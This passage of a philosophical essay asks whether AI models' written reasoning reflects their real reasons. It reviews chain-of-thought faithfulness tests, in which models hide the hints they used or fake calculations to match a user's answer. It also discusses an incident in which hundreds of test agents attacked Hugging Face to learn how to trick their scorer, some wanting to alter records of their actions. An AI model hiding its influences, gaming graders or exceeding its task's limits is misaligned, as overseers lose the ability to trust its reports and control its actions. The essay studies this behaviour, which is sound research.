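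But this explains only why the assistant counts as having both candidate reasons, and Nadia wants to know which one it acted on. She could look at what it does in weeks when the larger room is free only on a Tuesday. If it leaves her Tuesdays empty in those weeks, a preference for freeing her Tuesday makes better sense of the original move. When we reason this way about a person, we can usually rely on a fairly stable character. But Chalmers points out that a language model's verdict on many matters depends on how someone words the question. If the assistant protects Nadia's Tuesdays when she writes "please keep Tuesdays clear" and looks for larger rooms when she writes "Tuesdays clear if possible", there may be no single preference that fits everything it does. On an interpretive account, there might then be no fact about why it moved the meeting. A causalist could still say that one of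 the two preferences produced the move that morning.

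## Testing the reasons that language models give

Nadia could also ask the assistant why it moved the meeting, or read what it wrote before it acted. Developers train many language models to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This often improves results on problems that take several steps, and the text looks like a record of the model's reasons. If the assistant wrote "Tuesday should stay free, and Thursday has a slot" and then moved the meeting, its stated reason was to free Tuesday.

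Researchers call a chain of thought "faithful" if the stated reason is the real one. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which the steps a model writes down match the reasoning mechanisms it actually uses. This definition fits the causalist view, since a mechanism is something that produces a result. But the paper adds that these mechanisms are hard to interpret directly, so researchers usually detect unfaithfulness from inconsistent behaviour. Suppose a model answers yes when someone asks whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the question is reversed. If it gives a plausible argument each time, something other than these arguments is probably determining its answers.

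### Slipping the model a hint

The most common test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by Turpin and colleagues. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), they inserted text into a question to suggest a particular answer. This shifted the models' answers significantly, but their reasoning did not mention the suggestion.

Anthropic used this design in 2025 to test two models trained to reason at length, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. It compared the test to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam. The test has three steps.

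1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a different option.
3. If the model switches to that option, check whether its reasoning mentions using the hint.

There were six kinds of hint. In one, the user says which answer he favours. In another, the prompt contains ten worked examples with a black square beside each chosen option, followed by the real question with a square beside one of its options. A third looks like code leaked from the program that will mark the answer.

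According to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a forum post about the study, Claude mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and R1 did so 39% of the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* adds that the rates fell to 20% and 29% on potentially harmful prompts and were also lower on more complex questions. Some models have denied seeing a hint that demonstrably affected their answers.

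The forum post limits its conclusions to tasks that a model can do without writing out its reasoning. This limit matters because, if a model can answer a multiple-choice question without written reasoning, the reasoning it does write may have little to do with its answer. A model that needs to work through a long problem in writing is less able to reach its answer independently of what it writes.

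A backup reason could make a test of this kind give the wrong result, but the design mostly avoids this by counting a case only if the model chose a different option without the hint.

### A hint and an argument for the same answer

Anthropic later said in the documents it publishes with new models that this test no longer worked, because its recent models rarely used the hints. In 2026, Redwood Research's *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* contradicted this with a replication on thirty models. All the Claude models still followed hints, though less often when the hint was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, followed the black square in 24% of cases where the square pointed to a wrong answer.

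In all thirty models, the reasoning was more faithful when the hint was wrong than when it was right, with a median difference of 34 percentage points. Part of this difference came from questions that a model sometimes got right without the hint when asked again, so it may not have needed it. When Redwood removed those questions, the difference fell to 19 points but remained in every model.

Davidson's problem may explain some of the rest. Suppose a student who would have chosen B gets a note saying that the answer is C. She looks at C again, finds a good argument for it, and writes down C and the argument. The note helped to cause her answer, but her reason for choosing C may have been that the argument convinced her. Alice is in a similar position when the thought of seeing her assistant gets her out of bed but she goes to the office only for the e-mail. When the note is wrong, the student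 is less likely to find a convincing argument, so if she follows the note, she has little to cite besides the note itself.

Redwood counted a model's reasoning as faithful only if the reasoning mentioned the hint and the model probably would not have reached the same answer without the hint. By this standard, the student's explanation is unfaithful if she leaves out the note, even if the argument was her operative reason. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and the student's case shows how this is possible. But this would be a weak defense of a model that follows a wrong hint and invents an argument for it.

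To find out which case this is, we could leave the note in place and show the student a mistake in her argument. If she still answers C, she was probably relying on the note. If she goes back to B, the argument mattered. The standard hint test changes only the note, so it can't distinguish these cases.

The results also depend on which language model judges whether the reasoning is faithful. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, Redwood found R1's reasoning much more faithful than Anthropic had reported, but with the older Claude 3 Opus judging the same transcripts, its figure was close to Anthropic's. Redwood had no independent way to tell which judge was right. It also found that R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Anthropic had reported, and could not explain why.

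The recent evidence is mixed. In Redwood's tests, reasoning models whose weights are public mentioned the hints they followed more often than other models did. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though that study used only hints that gave the user's opinion. But among OpenAI's models, GPT-5 was fairly faithful, while the newest GPT-5.6 models rarely mentioned the hints they followed. Redwood could read only summaries of these models' reasoning, so it may have missed some mentions. An automated system ran the experiments, and the person who designed them was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

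### Changing the reasoning itself

Lanham and colleagues (2023) changed the chain of thought instead of the question. They cut the chain short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If a model's answer depends on its chain of thought, a mistake there should often change the answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models could still reach the correct answer after such changes to the chain.

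This suggests that the model did not rely on the text, but there are other explanations. The model may have corrected the mistake without writing the correction down. Or it may have relied on the text originally and used another route only when the text failed, in which case the written reason was operative. To rule out this second explanation, researchers would have to block the other route while they changed the text.

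*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes tests like these, which concern what it calls contextual faithfulness, from tests of *parametric* faithfulness. To test parametric faithfulness, researchers make the model unlearn what a step in its reasoning expresses and see whether its answer changes. Suppose a model writes that penguins are birds and concludes that they lay eggs. A contextual test might alter the sentence about birds, while a parametric test would try to remove the model's knowledge that penguins are birds. The two measures are related but asymmetric, so a result on one doesn't necessarily hold for the other.

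Another kind of test starts from the reasoning a model gives. *Position* (2026) describes it roughly as follows. A model receives a prompt p, writes the reasoning c, and gives an answer. Researchers then write a new prompt p′ that changes a factor that c presents as decisive. The reasoning is faithful if the model's answers to p and p′ are both what c implies. Nadia could test her assistant this way. If it moved the meeting to keep Tuesday free, it should leave a similar meeting where it is once she no longer minds working on Tuesdays.

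This test treats a stated reason as a commitment about what the model will do, and it can be run without knowing what happens inside the model. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) similarly said that existing tests in general can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how the model works internally.

The difference matters because different processes can produce the same output. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding that larger models can be unstable in how they reach an answer even when the answer stays the same. Suppose Nadia's assistant moves such meetings every week, but its preference for a free Tuesday produces the move in some weeks and its preference for a large room does in others. A causalist would say that the assistant's reason changes from week to week, but a consistency test would not reveal this.

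### Two ways to add 36 and 59

In some cases researchers can compare a model's explanation with what happens inside it. In 2025 interpretability researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the total, another computed the last digit, 5, and the two together gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and add the tens.

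In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral. They propose that the models add by manipulating the spirals for the two numbers, which would be even less like the method taught in school.

The addition example seems to favour the causal reading of faithfulness. Both methods give 95, and they agree on every other sum if carried out correctly. So someone who looked only at the model's answers could accept its explanation, even though it describes a process that did not happen. We need evidence about the process to know that the explanation is false.

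But this false explanation is about *how* the model got its answer, not its reason for giving it. A person who catches a ball may be wrong about how her brain worked out where the ball would land, and still be right that she ran to the left to catch it. Similarly, Claude could be wrong about its method of adding even if it gave 95 because that is the sum. So the example shows that models can describe their own workings falsely, but not that they are wrong about their reasons.

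The same researchers also studied cases that do concern reasons. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, the internal evidence showed that it got its answer from the square root of 64, as its written reasoning implied. In another case, it had to find the cosine of a large number, which it can't compute directly, and the user had suggested an answer. The model gave what looked like a calculation as its reason, but it had chosen the steps to arrive at the user's answer.

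A causalist can explain this easily. Sehon could also explain it by saying that the model directed its reasoning at agreeing with the user, and he could cite what the model would have written if the user had suggested a different number. But the internal evidence shows how the suggestion affected a particular calculation, whereas a change in the final answer would show only that the suggestion had some effect. The internal evidence is still incomplete, because the researchers' methods capture only part of what happens in the network.

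### Models that report their own preferences

An explanation is hard to check when nobody knows the right one. Plunkett, Reddy and Morris (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, dealt with this by training models to have particular preferences. A model might learn, for example, to give quiet surroundings twice as much weight as natural light when choosing between flats. The researchers could then ask how much weight it gave to each and compare its answer with what it had learned.

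The models reported these weights with some accuracy. Further training made these reports more accurate and also improved their reports on other complex decisions, including some that Plunkett and colleagues had not trained them to make in a particular way. This is the best evidence here that a model's statements about itself can be more than guesses, and it suggests that unfaithful explanations are not inevitable.

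But accurately reporting a weight may not amount to knowing the operative reason for a particular decision. The weights describe how a model tends to decide, and in a single decision both of its preferences might favour the same flat. Unless the model always takes both into account, it would need to report which of them it took into account on that occasion.

The accounts also differ on what makes these reports correct. Davidson would require the preferences to influence the model's choices in the way the model claims, while von Wright or Queloz would require only that the report fit the pattern of those choices. Anscombe would not count even an accurate report as practical knowledge if the model had only learned to describe itself as an observer would.

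### Why the agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 of the AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of computer security tasks, took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's early account was that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood disagreed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they judged that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand the scorer, the program that would mark their work, so that they could trick it.

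Part of the evidence was about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. The investigators used other AI agents to label the motives that appeared in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 in finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts, so at least 86 expressed both motives. Fewer wanted shared resources (66) or wanted to help other agents (21).

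These labels list candidate reasons. To identify the reasons the agents acted on, an AI analyst chose a primary motive for each agent. It chose understanding or getting access to the scorer for about 60% of agents, and finding solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30%. So the claim that the agents "mainly" wanted to understand the scorer is partly about how many agents had this as their primary motive. Wijk and colleagues warn that the two motives were often hard to separate, since an agent might study other agents' attempts to learn how the scorer had treated those attempts. They did not have time to check the labels in detail.

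The agents' situation supports the same conclusion. Within hours of starting to communicate, they had worked out how to produce the answer each task required. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it and would fail them for cheating. Many were confident that their task was impossible by the permitted method. An agent in this position would have little use for another copy of the answer, but could find information about the scorer very valuable.

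The agents were wrong about the check, because OpenAI wasn't using one, but a false belief can still be part of a reason.

Another piece of evidence that the agents wanted to trick the scorer is weaker. Activity in the attack dropped when they found nothing that would help them do so. But many agents had stopped running at about the same time, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and this would have reduced activity whatever the agents wanted.

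We also need a reason to trust what the agents wrote. Many of them were interested in altering the records of their actions but didn't seem interested in altering their reasoning, and OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought. So the agents probably didn't write their reasoning to mislead a reader. But the hint tests show that a chain of thought can leave out an important influence even when there is no sign of an attempt to hide it.

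In a forum discussion, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader objected that the investigators apparently couldn't run experiments in which they removed one factor at a time, because OpenAI had shut down the model behind about 95% of the agents. With access to that model, someone could have told new agents that no one would check how they got their answers, and seen whether they still joined the attack. The reader also complained that GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis, though agents running on the same model had taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues share this worry. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying and may have described their reasoning too charitably.

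### Who could accept the judgement

Sehon's method leads to this judgement quite directly, if he would count the agents as having goals. The attack was a reasonable way to look for information about the scorer, given what the agents believed, but a poor way to get answers they could already produce. Von Wright and Queloz would also look at how the attack fits with everything else the agents did. Most of the agents' shared work over the previous day and a half had gone into ways of fooling the scorer.

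Fritts would say that the attack was part of this larger project. Wijk and colleagues say almost the same thing, reporting that the attack grew out of the agents' joint work on the scorer. But some agents may have joined to get solutions to their own tasks, so the history of the whole project doesn't show what each of them was doing.

For Anscombe and Ginet, the chains of thought matter most because the agents wrote them while acting, not afterwards in answer to an investigator's questions. If an agent wrote that it would join in order to learn about the scorer, and this thought guided what it did next, the case comes close to meeting their conditions. Many agents were less definite. Wijk and colleagues say that the agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something interesting to share.

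A Davidsonian could accept the judgement as a probable conclusion about causes, but would still want the experiment that nobody could run. Suppose that an agent had both motives but joined because it wanted solutions. Its reasoning might still have mentioned the scorer more often than the solutions, because the other agents were constantly discussing the scorer.

None of these accounts conflicts with OpenAI's own explanation of the agents' behaviour. In a passage that Reece (2026) quotes, OpenAI says a "key driver" was that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible. Sandis distinguishes a reason why someone acts from a reason for which they act, and this persistence is a reason of the first kind for the attack on Hugging Face. An agent could have joined the attack without treating its own persistence as a reason to do so. Its persistence explains why it kept looking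 for a way to pass, and its interest in the scorer explains why it looked there.

### Prediction, repair and blame

These tests can seem to assume that Davidson was right. A researcher changes a hint and checks whether the model's answer changes, which is how scientists look for causes in other fields. The tests also detect influences that were never candidate reasons. For example, a black square marking one option can affect a model's answer even if nothing in the model amounts to a belief that the marked option is correct.

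But Sehon relies on the same sort of evidence when he asks what Alice would have done if the mail server had been down. He can accept that the hint caused the answer but deny that this makes it the model's reason. Changing the prompt also reveals little about what happens between the prompt and the answer, where Davidson's view requires a desire and a belief to act as causes. So the hint tests identify causes of a model's outputs without showing that its operative reasons are causes. Experiments that change a model's internal states come closer to testing Davidson's view, if researchers can identify which states amount to desires and beliefs.

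How much this matters depends on what we want to know. If Nadia wants to predict what her assistant will do with next week's meetings, a reliable pattern is enough, whether a preference for free Tuesdays causes the pattern or is just the best description of it. The causes matter more if she wants to predict its behaviour in an unfamiliar situation, since two processes that produced the same behaviour in every case she has seen may produce different behaviour in the next one.

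Engineers who want to change a system's behaviour need to know what causes it, including causes that are not reasons. In the Hugging Face case, they might make the agents less persistent or remove the impossible tasks. Knowing the agents' reasons would also help. If the agents wanted to understand the scorer, telling them truthfully how it worked might have removed their motive. If they wanted the solutions, guarding those would have made more sense. Engineers can use this information without deciding whether a reason is operative *in virtue of* being a cause.

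People disagree about whether it makes sense to blame an AI system, and OpenAI's responsibility may depend more on what it could have foreseen than on what the agents wanted. But if we do judge the agents, what they knew matters as well as why they acted. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one continued because the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it.

The choice between the accounts can also affect judgments of blame, as in the case of the man who poisoned Charles. If two agents left identical records but different wishes moved them to attack, Davidson could judge their motives differently, while someone who relied only on the best interpretation of what they said and did could not.
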